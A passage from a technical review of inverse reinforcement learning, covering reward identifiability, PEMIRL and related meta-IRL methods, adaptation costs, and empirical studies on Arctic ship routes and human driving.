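|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| **+1** | 4.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| **−1** | −2.7 | −10 | −1.9 |

A constant added to the reward at every step can change what a robot does if the training runs all had the same length but the new environment allows runs to end early, for example when a walking robot falls over. With a constant of +1, a robot never finishes its task because each extra step adds reward, and with −1 it prefers falling into a pit because that ends the run sooner.

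If the training runs could also end early, the experts' behaviour contains information about the constant, because an expert who hurries to the end values extra steps differently from one who prolongs the run. Suppose the learner treats the end as one more state and sets both its potential h and its true value V\* to zero. If that state is linked to the others, then V\* − h is zero everywhere and the constant disappears.

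Restricting the form of the reward can also remove the free constant. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm whose reward was its sales plus its remaining capital minus its investment. The model had 400 states, including an exogenous productivity level, and an unrestricted reward was not identifiable. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of those three quantities, two experts in different environments were enough to recover the weights exactly. No weighted sum of the three is the same in every state, so adding a constant would give a reward outside the allowed form. A neural network with a bias term in its last layer can still add a constant. A user could instead set the reward of one reference state to zero in every task, but this assumes that all the experts value that state equally.

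### Latent values are only labels

The values of m have no fixed meaning. Suppose one training run uses 0.2 for "right" and 0.8 for "left". Swapping the two values throughout the inference model, reward, potential and policy would leave every trajectory and every loss unchanged. A second run may well learn the swapped version, so comparing values of m between runs requires first matching them to behaviour.

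When m is continuous, the distances between its values are also arbitrary. A relabelling can stretch one part of the range and compress another, so the midpoint between the values for two goals may not represent a goal halfway between them. MH-AIRL fixes the distribution of m in advance, which rules out some relabellings but not all. For example, if m is uniform between 0 and 1, replacing it with 1 − m leaves its distribution unchanged.

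Yu and colleagues' tests support treating m as a label. In a maze task whose true variable had three dimensions, PEMIRL scored −10.6 with a one-dimensional m, −14.1 with three dimensions and −15.4 with five, where higher is better, so matching the true number of dimensions brought no advantage. A one-dimensional m can still label many goals because each goal can have a different value.

### What do more experts add?

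Adding tasks does not resolve the ambiguity in each task's reward. In the corridor, ten experts with ten different action-dependent rewards give 140 independent constraints on 210 unknowns, which leaves the same 7 degrees of freedom per task as before. The other tasks help only if one assumes the rewards have something in common.

Seeing *one* reward under different dynamics is much more useful. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward can determine it up to a constant, even if it depends on actions, provided that their environments or discounts differ in the right way. The corridor with normal and swapped motor wires is an example. Suppose a candidate reward explains one expert under each wiring. It then differs from the true reward by a shaping term with some potential w₁ under the normal wiring, and by one with some potential w₂ under the swapped wiring. These are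 two descriptions of the same difference, so they have to agree for every cell and button:

1. "Stay" does the same thing under both wirings, which forces w₁ and w₂ to be equal. Call both of them w.
2. "Left" moves the robot left under one wiring and right under the other, so w must be the same in the cells on either side of the robot. This makes w equal in all odd cells and equal in all even cells.
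3. In cell 3, one of those moves hits the wall and leaves the robot in place, so w must also be the same in cells 2 and 3. This joins the odd and even cells.

The potential is therefore constant, and the candidate differs from the true reward only by a constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the general condition as an intersection. Let U_P be the set of all shaping terms h(s) − γE[h(s′)] under dynamics P. With two dynamics P₀ and P₁, the data leave only the ambiguity in

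U_P₀ ∩ U_P₁

and the two experts determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant exactly when this intersection contains only constants. Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a calculation. One builds a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and checks whether its rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid with 100 cells, changing how often moves went astray was also enough, as was changing only the discount.

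A learned reward can predict behaviour in a particular new environment without matching the true reward. If observing an expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward further, then every reward that fits the existing experts gives the right policy there.

Multi-task methods can easily waste this information. In the MH-AIRL benchmark with walking robots of different masses, the goal stays the same while the dynamics vary, as identification requires. But a reward that takes the whole task variable as input can encode a separate goal for each mass. To use the shared goal, the reward would have to receive only the part of the task variable that describes the goal, as in Gui and colleagues' method, which represents goal and dynamics separately.

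### When the experts fit only approximately

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can be very misleading when a reward fits only approximately. Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, plus a small amount β if the agent chooses action 0 in state 0.

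Suppose the learner returns the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment actions have no effect, so the expert is also exactly optimal for the reversed reward. In the second they have almost no effect, so the expert is nearly optimal for it. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, however small, so checking it would not reveal the problem. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, the true reward favours staying, but an agent optimising the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity.

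Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*, which measure how different the two sets of shaping terms are. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly explains both experts will also work well under any other dynamics. With one expert, they can guarantee good transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

This applies to AIRL because its training always stops short of the optimum. If the robot's choices made little difference in the training environments, a discriminator output close to ½ in all of them is only weak evidence that the learned reward is correct.

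### Choosing demonstrations and handling the remaining doubt

If the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose where the expert should demonstrate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. The method first requests demonstrations under each available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the dynamics expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. In the two-state example, it would favour an environment where the agent's actions have a large effect.

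After n rounds, the error in the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes one expert with one unchanging goal, so applying the method to mixed data would require knowing which demonstrations share a task.

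Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that when no further demonstrations are available, most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that fit the data. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. This loss measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use. In the conveyor example, suppose the only candidates are the rewards for cells 2 and 3. Once the belt is off, this policy splits its time almost equally between the two cells and loses about half of the available reward in either case. A loss that large is a good reason to ask for another demonstration.

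Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead minimise the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set, which amounts to planning with the average reward. In the conveyor example, the average reward is 0.5 in cell 2 and about 0.56 in cell 3, so the robot would always go to cell 3, which is ideal for task B but useless for task A. The result also depends on how the candidate rewards are weighted, and Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform weighting can favour some policies over others.

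A meta-learner could take its weights from earlier tasks. PEMIRL draws a single m̂ from q(m|τ) and trains on its reward, but it could average r(s,m) over many draws. The weights would stay fixed during the run, so the tasks' separate constants would only shift the average reward by a constant. Averaging would help when a recording stops too early to reveal the goal, but not with tasks A and B on the belt, because PEMIRL has learned the same reward for both.

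## How quickly do learned rewards adapt to new tasks?

Even a correctly recovered reward only defines the goal, and the robot still has to learn how to reach it. How quickly it adapts to a new task depends on how many demonstrations it needs, how many gradient updates it takes to fit the reward to them, and how many environment steps it takes to train a policy on that reward. PEMIRL needs only one demonstration and no updates to the reward. But training a policy on the inferred reward still takes millions of steps, most of which would be necessary even with the true reward.

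Adapting to a new task can require an expert's time for demonstrations, computing time for gradient updates, and a simulator or real robot for environment steps. PEMIRL needed 5.4 million environment steps to train a new policy in a maze and 18 million for a four-legged robot. At 20 actions a second, a real robot would have to practise for about three days to complete the first number of steps and more than ten to complete the second.

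If the environment has not changed, the robot can skip this practice and run the policy from meta-training with the inferred context m̂. Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL with and without the practice in 2019.

### One demonstration in a familiar environment

They used four simulated domains:

- in Point-Maze, a point had to move around a barrier to a goal;
- in Ant, a four-legged robot had to walk forwards or backwards;
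- in Sweeper, a robot arm had to sweep an object to a goal;
- in Sawyer Pusher, a different arm had to push a mug to a goal.

Ant had two tasks, so the demonstration only had to show which of two familiar directions was correct. The other domains had 100 meta-training tasks and 30 test tasks, which differed in the position of the goal.

PEMIRL was compared with three other methods. AIRL was trained on the pooled demonstrations without a context variable. Meta-IL is the imitation learner that also initialises PEMIRL's inference model. Meta-InfoGAIL adds InfoGAIL's discriminator and training objective to Meta-IL. The table shows the average true return over five runs (higher is better).

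| | Point-Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | −5.2 | 968.8 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| **PEMIRL** | −7.4 | 846.2 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| **Meta-InfoGAIL** | −7.7 | 871.9 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| **Meta-IL** | −6.7 | 218.5 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| **AIRL** | −18.2 | 127.6 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| **Random policy** | −51.4 | −55.7 | −259.7 | −106.9 |

PEMIRL closed between 88% and 95% of the gap between a random policy and the expert. Meta-InfoGAIL performed about as well except on Sweeper, where PEMIRL was modestly better. Meta-IL was also close to PEMIRL except on Ant, probably because small copying errors quickly ruin a walking gait. AIRL did much worse than PEMIRL in every domain, as expected, since it learns one reward for all the goals.

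These results concern policies from meta-training, not learned rewards. They show that one demonstration is enough to identify a task similar to the training tasks, and an imitation learner can also do this.

### The same goal under new dynamics

The learned reward matters more when the environment changes after the demonstration. Yu and colleagues borrowed two such changes from Fu and colleagues' AIRL paper. In Point-Maze-Shift, the barrier moved from the left side to the right, which blocked the demonstrated route. In Disabled-Ant, the robot's two front legs were shortened and disabled, so it needed a very different gait. The learner then either ran its old policy or trained a new one with TRPO on its learned reward.

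| | Point-Maze-Shift | Disabled-Ant |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy: Meta-IL** | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| **Old policy: Meta-InfoGAIL** | −29.4 | −51.1 |
| **Old policy: PEMIRL** | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| **New policy on AIRL's reward** | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| **New policy on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator** | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| **New policy on PEMIRL's reward** | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| **Expert** | −5.4 | 331.2 |

All the old policies failed, including PEMIRL's. In the maze, they still steered towards the right-hand side, where the barrier now stood. Comparing them with a newly trained policy is a little unfair, because they hadn't trained in the changed environment. But policies trained there on the other two learned signals did no better than the old ones, so PEMIRL's advantage must come from its reward.

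Yu and colleagues attribute the failure of Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator to its output becoming uniform once the policy matches the experts. Another possible reason is that this discriminator does not receive the task variable m, so it could not favour one goal over another at any point in training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show how well a discriminator that does receive the task, such as SMILe's, would work as a reward.

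On Disabled-Ant, the new policy reached only 46% of the expert's score. In Fu and colleagues' similar single-task test, a policy trained on AIRL's reward reached 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. Most of PEMIRL's shortfall therefore probably comes from AIRL itself rather than from having to infer the task. Point-Maze-Shift is the stronger test of adaptation because both the goal and the barrier's position were new.

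### What the ablations add

Yu and colleagues ran their ablations on Point-Maze-Shift, again training a new policy on each learned reward.

| | Return |
|---|---|
| **PEMIRL, three-dimensional m** | −14.1 |
| **One-dimensional m** | −10.6 |
| **Five-dimensional m** | −15.4 |
| **No information term** | −39.2 |
| **PEMIRL in a maze with noisy movement** | −17.4 |
| **Meta-IL in a maze with noisy movement** | −30.6 |

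Removing the information term hurt performance the most. In this maze, the reward learned with a context variable but no information term was about 10 points worse than the one from ordinary AIRL, which has no context variable and so ignores the task.

The number of dimensions mattered much less, and every choice did far better than the best competing method's −28.6.

PEMIRL's first lemma assumes deterministic dynamics, and the noisy maze tested the method when that assumption fails. The maze measured 60 × 100 cm, and each movement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. PEMIRL lost about three points, so it tolerates small random errors. The result is weak evidence of how it would perform in environments where chance has a large effect.

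PEMIRL scores −9.0 on Point-Maze-Shift in the main results but −14.1 in the ablations, for what appears to be the same method and maze. The difference is more than four times the standard deviation between runs, and the paper does not explain it. The main experiment may have used a one-dimensional m, whose score of −10.6 is much closer to −9.0. PEMIRL closes 84% of the gap between the best competing method and the expert using the main figure, and 62% using the ablation figure. It is clearly ahead of the competing methods in either case, but the claim that it comes close to the expert depends on the main figure.

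### Inferring a reward is cheap, using it is not

PEMIRL saves some computing time by not retraining the reward for each new task, but this saving is small compared with the time it takes to train a policy.

| Environment steps | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta-training, paid once** | 32 million | 13.8 million |
| **New policy on PEMIRL's reward** | 5.4 million | 18 million |
| **New policy on the true reward** | 4 million | 15 million |

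For the ant, adapting to a single changed environment took more steps than all of meta-training. In the maze, six adaptations would take about as many steps as meta-training. Meta-training took about 2 hours for the maze and 40 hours for the ant on one graphics card of the time.

Training on the learned reward took 35% more steps than training on the true reward in the maze and 20% more for the ant. Yu and colleagues call this comparable data efficiency. But the step counts do not reflect final scores, and the ant trained on PEMIRL's reward finished with less than half the expert's score.

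Even a perfect reward would have saved only 3 million of the ant's 18 million steps, so a large reduction has to come from faster policy learning. One approach is to prepare a policy for many possible rewards in advance. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses *behaviour foundation models*, which learn without rewards and can then adapt to an unfamiliar reward function over a few attempts. If such a model could take PEMIRL's inferred reward as input, it might avoid most of the new training. But these models usually learn from a fixed dataset, and the shifted maze and the disabled ant require generalising across environments, which the paper identifies as one of the remaining gaps.

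### When more demonstrations do not help

PEMIRL can infer a new task's reward from one demonstration because meta-training has already narrowed down the possible rewards. Without meta-training, where the expert gives demonstrations can matter more than how many they give.

Villin and colleagues learned a reward from 100 demonstrations in small random environments, then measured the policy's largest loss over 1,000 unfamiliar dynamics. The loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one set of dynamics and 0.03 when the expert rotated evenly through ten sets. They also proved that more demonstrations under the same dynamics cannot remove the part of this loss that comes from the reward's remaining ambiguity.

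A second experiment used sets of 100 mazes with different walls but the same three goals. Choosing the most informative maze each time produced as good a learned reward after 20 demonstrations as rotating through the mazes did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When the expert can't reach a goal, it moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

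This suggests an easy way to improve PEMIRL when one recording leaves the reward uncertain. A second demonstration under different dynamics may help more than many repetitions under the original ones. But Villin and colleagues' experiments used a single reward function across all the dynamics and a finite set of states, so nobody yet knows how large the benefit would be for a task-conditioned reward on a robot.

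### Sharing the work of reward inference

An online platform may need rewards for thousands of users, and then even a moderate cost per reward adds up. Tran and colleagues reduce it by assuming that the users' policies are mixtures of a few shared patterns. For each user i, they write the logarithm of the action probabilities, measured relative to a reference action, as

Θᵢ = Wᵢ₁φ₁ + … + Wᵢₖφₖ

All users share the k functions φ, but each user has their own weights W. Converting such a function into a reward takes the most computation. Under the method's assumptions, this step is linear apart from a fixed offset and a normalising term, which the implementation ignores. The method can therefore convert each φ once and combine the resulting rewards using each user's weights. With k = 4 and 128 users, this takes 4 conversions instead of 128. A new user adds k weights, which a classifier can fit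 to the user's recorded actions.

In tests of the multi-task method, fitting 16 times as many tasks took only about 1.8 times as long. With 128 tasks, the method was 4 to 13 times faster than the corresponding single-task method. It also learned more accurate rewards for states that a user had never visited but other users had. In a simulated recommender system, the correlation with the true reward in such states was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for the single-task method. The experiments fitted all the tasks together, so they did not measure how well the method handles a user added later.

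Learning the rewards requires only recorded data, whereas PEMIRL must run its policy in a simulator. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment still requires known dynamics and a planner. Tran and colleagues tested such predictions only in the recommender system, which was small enough for exact planning.

### Extending PEMIRL to large populations

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, a 2024 conference paper posted as a preprint in 2025, extends PEMIRL to *mean-field games*. In these games, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population over states, written μ, rather than to each other agent separately. For example, a taxi driver cares how many empty taxis are in each district, but not which ones. At equilibrium, the policy is optimal given μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy.

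The method, PEMMFIRL, learns a reward f(s,a,μ,m) from unlabelled demonstrations, with m again standing for the task. It needs a separate μ for each value of m, so it weights the demonstrations by the inference model. If q assigns a recording a probability of 0.9 for one task and 0.1 for another, the recording counts towards both populations in those proportions. (The published formula omits a division by p(m). With two equally common tasks, each estimated distribution therefore sums to ½ instead of 1.)

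In PEMIRL's adversarial training, only the information term updates q. With this weighting, PEMMFIRL can also train q through the loss for matching the experts, because a wrong q gives a wrong μ and so a poorer fit to the demonstrations. The reward has no separate shaping term.

The experiments tested PEMMFIRL on simulated models of virus infection, malware spread and investment in product quality. Each model had two actions, at most ten states and two values of m. In the infection model, for example, m set the penalty for social distancing at 0.5 or 1. The competing methods were MF-AIRL, which is AIRL for mean-field games, and PLIRL, which treats the population as a single cooperating agent. Neither has a context variable. PEMMFIRL's policies were closer to the experts' and earned nearly the same return, and its results varied 32% less on average. But the test tasks used the same two values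 of m as the training tasks, so the experiments show that PEMMFIRL can distinguish between two known rewards but don't test whether it can adapt to a new one.

The researchers also applied PEMMFIRL to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, divided into a 10 × 10 grid. They assumed two kinds of driver preference and compared the learned policy with the optimal policy of a 2019 pricing model. Depending on the price ceiling, the learned policy's average profit was 2.3% to 3.4% higher, or 11 to 16 cents per ride, and its number of passengers was 0.4% to 0.7% lower. The profit function depends on m, which the 2019 model does not include, so the comparison favours PEMMFIRL. It does not measure how quickly the method adapts either.

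### Building a reward for one target task

*Generalize and Guide* (2026) starts from the observation that meta-training is wasteful if the user wants only one new task. It also requires access to the training environments. That was easy for Yu and colleagues, whose tasks in each domain shared one environment, but a collection of household robot recordings may come from hundreds of kitchens that nobody can recreate. The proposed method, MPG, uses demonstrations of related tasks but runs its policy only in the target environment. Its reward has two parts:

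R = d(s,a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The discriminator d receives a demonstration of the target task and estimates whether an action in a given state is what an expert at that task would do. During training, it receives demonstrations from all tasks. Steps from the same task as the demonstration count as positive examples, while steps from other tasks and from the current policy count as negative. This lets it learn from related tasks what expert behaviour looks like when objects and starting positions vary.

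The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training fixes p at 0 in expert states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, but if the robot has moved from s to s′, p(s) can exceed p(s′) by at most a small amount ζ. Suppose the corridor expert visited cells 0 to 3. The robot can step from cell −1 to cell 0, so p is at most ζ in cell −1, and likewise at most 2ζ in cell −2 and 3ζ in cell −3. With the published settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, the robot earns 0.1 for each step back towards the expert's cells and loses 0.1 for each step away.

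The second part is potential-based shaping with h = −λp and no discount. Unlike AIRL, MPG keeps its shaping because it speeds up training. The remaining part, d, is not a transferable reward. *Generalize and Guide* acknowledges that the reward develops together with the policy and cannot train a new policy from scratch.

The tests covered a maze, block stacking and seven robot manipulation tasks. The learner received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task, plus 200 of each related task. The table shows average success rates over the nine tasks for MPG and the nine methods it was compared with.

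| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **MPG** | 81.2% |
| **Cloning, conditioned on a demonstration** | 40.7% |
| **Cloning, target demonstrations only** | 37.2% |
| **GAIL** | 35.9% |
| **Cloning with a transformer** | 32.5% |
| **AIRL, conditioned on a demonstration** | 26.1% |
| **Goal Proximity** | 19.0% |
| **DVD** | 14.6% |
| **SQIL** | 14.4% |
| **PEMIRL** | 11.0% |

MPG had the highest average score on every task except the maze, where Goal Proximity, which rewards progress towards the goal, scored 96.0% to MPG's 94.1%. MPG's lead over the best competitor on each task averaged 24.7 percentage points. Its lead shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. With 200 target demonstrations, it succeeded 85% of the time on five tasks, compared with an average of 70% for cloning, SQIL and GAIL.

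PEMIRL's low score does not show that its rewards adapt badly, because the target task was part of its meta-training and it had to split a fixed training budget among all the tasks. MPG's learning curves cover 6 to 12 million steps, while PEMIRL needed 32 million to converge on Yu and colleagues' much simpler maze. PEMIRL was also the only method that did not start from a cloned policy. The comparison is good evidence against meta-training for a single target task, but it does not show which method would be better if there were many.

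DVD gives more direct evidence of whether a finished reward is useful. It trains a similar discriminator on demonstrations alone, then keeps it fixed while a policy learns from it. The policy learned to score well without doing the task. MPG avoids this by continually adding the policy's latest behaviour to the negative examples. This makes the reward harder to exploit but ties it to one training run, so a changed environment would require another run of several million steps.

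### The three costs compared

The table leaves out the cost of meta-training and gives the amounts used in each method's experiments.

| | Demonstrations of the new task | Updates to the reward | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PEMIRL** | 1 | None | None in the same environment; 5.4 million steps (maze) or 18 million (ant) after a change |
| **PEMMFIRL** | 1 | None | Finds a new equilibrium policy |
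| **SMILe** | 1 to 8 | Learns no separate reward | None |
| **Gleave and Habryka, penalty** | 2 | Fits new weights near the average | Exact planning with known dynamics |
| **Xu and colleagues** | 5 in the simulated houses | Up to 20 gradient steps | Exact planning with known dynamics |
| **Wang and colleagues** | About 10 | 10 rounds of AIRL | Part of the same 10 rounds |
| **Tran and colleagues** | 100 to 10,000 recorded decisions | Fits k weights | Planning with known dynamics |
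| **MPG** | 2 to 25 | Continue throughout policy training | Learning curves of 6 to 12 million steps |

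## Does an inferred latent variable help on real demonstrations?

An inferred latent variable did not help in the most carefully controlled test so far, an August 2026 study of Arctic shipping. A flexible reward shared by all ships predicted their routes better than the same reward with a latent variable for each ship. Studies of drivers, mice and robot arms report gains from using several rewards, but most did not compare them with an equally flexible shared model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from hidden preferences.

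### Why simulated tasks cannot settle the question

PEMIRL did well on simulated tasks that Yu and colleagues designed to differ, and the simulated lane-change study assigned its drivers their styles in advance. Such benchmarks test whether a method can recover a hidden variable that is known to exist, but they can't show whether a real dataset contains one.

People who want the same things can behave differently because their circumstances differ. If one ship is always slower than another, its captain may be more cautious, or it may serve a port surrounded by ice. If the state includes the ice, a single reward for sailing fast in open water and slowly in ice can explain both ships' speeds. A latent variable is useful only for differences in behavior that the state doesn't explain.

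PEMIRL adds a latent variable to maximum-entropy IRL and also replaces the reward, often a weighted sum of features, with a neural network. Either change could improve the predictions, so comparing PEMIRL with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL does not isolate the effect of the latent variable. A *capacity-matched* comparison removes only the latent variable and keeps the network, the data and the training budget the same.

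### A matched comparison on Arctic voyages

*Does Latent Context Help?* made this comparison using 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, recorded between July and October from 2016 to 2024. The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. The 20 state features cover the wind, waves and ice, the ship's position, the distance and direction to its destination, and nine fixed properties of the ship.

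No ship appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so the models had to predict the moves of 41 ships they had never encountered. The researchers compared three rewards:

- a linear reward, shared by all ships and learned by maximum-entropy IRL;
- a nonlinear reward, also shared, learned by a version of AIRL without a separate shaping term;
- the same nonlinear reward with an eight-dimensional latent for each ship, which a PEMIRL-style network infers from three of the ship's other voyages.

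The table converts the average log-likelihoods into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the ship's actual move. Choosing at random among the possible moves would give about 15%.

| | Each ship counts equally | Each move counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear, shared** | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| **Nonlinear, shared** | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| **Nonlinear, with a latent per ship** | 19.8% | 19.8% |

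When each ship counts equally, the shared nonlinear reward raised the likelihood by 50.9%, and adding the latent then lowered it by 16.5%. When each move counts equally, the gain was 30.3% and the drop was 12.0%. The model with the latent still clearly beats the linear one, so the latent would have looked helpful if the comparison had left out the shared nonlinear reward.

Much of the nonlinear reward's advantage came from avoiding very bad predictions. On the ship that the linear reward predicted worst, the nonlinear reward raised the typical probability from 0.6% to 22%. The three models also ranked in the same order on voyages from later months and when the researchers inferred the latent variable only from each ship's earliest voyages.

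### What the latent had learned

Changing the latent alone varied the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did. But a linear regression could largely recover the ship's nine fixed properties from the latent (R² = 0.63), and the shared reward already received those properties as input.

The identity of the ship explained 33% of the variation between voyages in measures such as speed, turning and straightness. To find out why the ships differed, the researchers divided the variance between groups of voyages by the variance within them. The ratio was 2.45 when voyages were grouped by route, but only 0.83 when they were grouped by ship. Ships differed strongly in speed, with a ratio of 2.47, but hardly at all in the shape of their paths, where no ratio exceeded 0.38.

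The differences in speed also shrank when the researchers subtracted each route's average from its voyages, with the ratio falling from 3.66 to 0.44. But the analysis covered only about four voyages per route (330 voyages on 82 routes). If only one ship sails a route, subtracting the route's average also removes anything distinctive about that ship, so the drop probably overstates how much of the difference is due to the route.

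The researchers also tested whether a latent would help if the reward did not receive the ship's nine fixed properties. They registered this test in advance, with the hypothesis that the latent might make up for the missing information. It didn't help, as the shared reward reached a typical probability of 25.1%, compared with 20.9% for the model with a latent. Both models did slightly better than when the reward received these properties, so the properties apparently weren't needed to predict a ship's direction, and the latent had little to make up for.

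Hiding the destination would have been a stronger test of the latent variable. In Yu and colleagues' maze, the latent variable had to represent the goal, but in the Arctic task the state already includes the distance and direction to the destination. The latent variable could therefore help only by capturing differences between ships that have the same destination and face the same conditions.

A replication in the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence ranked the two nonlinear models in the same order. The nonlinear reward raised the likelihood by 8.5% per move, compared with 30.3% in the Arctic, and adding the latent variable lowered it by 12.8%. The smaller gain from the nonlinear reward fits the explanation that it helps mainly by representing how ships respond to ice. But the replication used only one random seed and had no data on wind or waves.

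### Could the model have found a hidden style?

The latent variable could have failed either because the ships had no hidden preferences that mattered or because the inference network was too weak to find them. To find out which, the researchers generated artificial voyages with two built-in styles.

In one test, the two styles preferred different compass directions. A model given the correct style labels could have raised the log-likelihood by 0.133 nats per move, which means the typical probability it assigned to a move would have been about 14% higher. A classifier that used PEMIRL's latent to predict the style was right only half the time, so the latent did not separate the styles at all. The model with a latent again did worse than the one without.

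In another test, ships with different styles preferred different latitudes, and the researchers varied the strength of the preference. The model with a latent did worse than the model without one at every strength, including zero, where the styles did not differ. The gap at zero was 0.093 nats per move, compared with 0.128 on the real Arctic voyages, so most of the Arctic gap may come from the difficulty of training a model with a latent. These tests used one seed and ten test ships, so the exact figures are uncertain.

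The route analysis is therefore the best evidence that the Arctic ships had little hidden style. PEMIRL's poor predictions are weaker evidence, because a better inference network might have found more. The predictions do show that this version of PEMIRL was not worth using on these data.

### Training new policies on the learned rewards

Next, the researchers froze each reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured how often the policy reached its destination within 512 steps on test voyages. The table also includes the original AIRL, which has a separate shaping term, Yu and colleagues' own PEMIRL code, and GAIL's discriminator used as a reward.

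| | Typical probability of the actual move | New policy reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Random moves** | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| **Linear, shared** | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| **Nonlinear, shared** | 22.5% | 59.1 ± 1.1% |
| **Nonlinear, with a latent per ship** | 19.8% | 59.2 ± 5.2% |
| **Original AIRL, state-only reward** | 23.8% | 80.9 ± 6.1% |
| **Original PEMIRL code** | 27.6% | 35 ± 24% |
| **GAIL's discriminator** | 25.2% | 61.7 ± 10.6% |

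The latent made no difference in this study, while AIRL's separate state-only reward was about 22 percentage points better than the combined reward. The matched comparison with and without the latent used only the combined reward, so the study doesn't show what a latent would add to a state-only reward.

Reaching the destination is also a poor measure of personal style because every captain tries to do that, so a latent that perfectly captured a captain's preferred course might not raise this score. The new policies also operated in the same waters under the same rules of movement, which makes this test easier than earlier ones with blocked mazes and disabled robots. That may be why even GAIL's discriminator did as well as the two matched nonlinear rewards.

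Policies trained on the linear reward reached the goal only 38.5% of the time at their peak, then got worse with more training as they learned to stay in high-reward cells. Yet routes generated directly from the linear reward were the most realistic. They averaged 0.77 times the correct length, while routes from the two matched nonlinear rewards were 12 to 14 times too long, even though those rewards predicted the next move well.

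### The original code predicted best

Yu and colleagues' original code had the highest likelihood of any IRL method in the study, which complicates the result. The study's researchers do not attribute this to the code's latent variable. The code also trains the policy to copy the experts' actions, and its likelihood was about the same as that of plain behavioural cloning, which has no latent. Its inference model also collapsed during training. This explanation is plausible, but running the original code without its latent would test it more directly.

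The reward from this code was unreliable for training new policies. With one seed, the policies reached the goal 9.3% of the time, about as often as with random moves. Adding the learned shaping term back raised the average success rate over three seeds from 35% to 43%, so the reward did contain useful information. But results varied so much between seeds that this gain could be due to chance.

The study's largest limitation is that the models predicted only direction, although ships differed most in speed. A latent variable might still help a model that also chooses speed. The main results come from one region and three seeds, and the researchers designed the route analysis after running their main experiments.

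### Personal rewards for drivers

Drivers on the same road seem more likely to differ in ways the state does not record, and two studies from 2020 found that separate rewards predicted their behavior better than a shared one. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) learned a reward for each of 100 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway. After five seconds, the predicted positions were off by 2.07 m on average, compared with 2.68 m when all drivers shared one reward.

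This comparison favours the personal rewards. The researchers cut each drive of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 overlapping five-second windows and randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. A typical test window therefore shares about four of its five seconds with a training window, so the personal reward may reflect the traffic in that minute as well as the driver's preferences. It also required data from the driver being tested, while PEMIRL has to infer a reward for someone new.

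Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) came closer to this in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. They learned rewards from 210 trajectories through roundabouts, then used the first part of each new trajectory to choose a reward for predicting the rest. Predictions from a single shared reward had an average error of 9.91 m. Sorting drivers into three groups reduced it to 8.67 m, and averaging the rewards of the 19 most similar trajectories reduced it to 6.46 m.

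This is the clearest case here of an inferred reward helping to predict unfamiliar drivers. However, the lowest error is somewhat optimistic because the reported number of neighbours was the one that worked best. All the rewards were weighted sums of three features, for speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Neither driving study tested a more flexible shared reward, which accounted for all of the latent variable's apparent benefit in the Arctic study.

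A much larger dataset suggests that personal style is real but adds little to predictions. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving by 465 people. They did not use IRL, but they separated the driver's influence from that of the circumstances. Driving conditions and vehicle type explained 29% to 60% of the variance in simple measures of behaviour. Among recordings with the same vehicle model and similar conditions, a trained network still ranked a pair from the same driver above a pair from different drivers 81% of the time, where chance is 50%.

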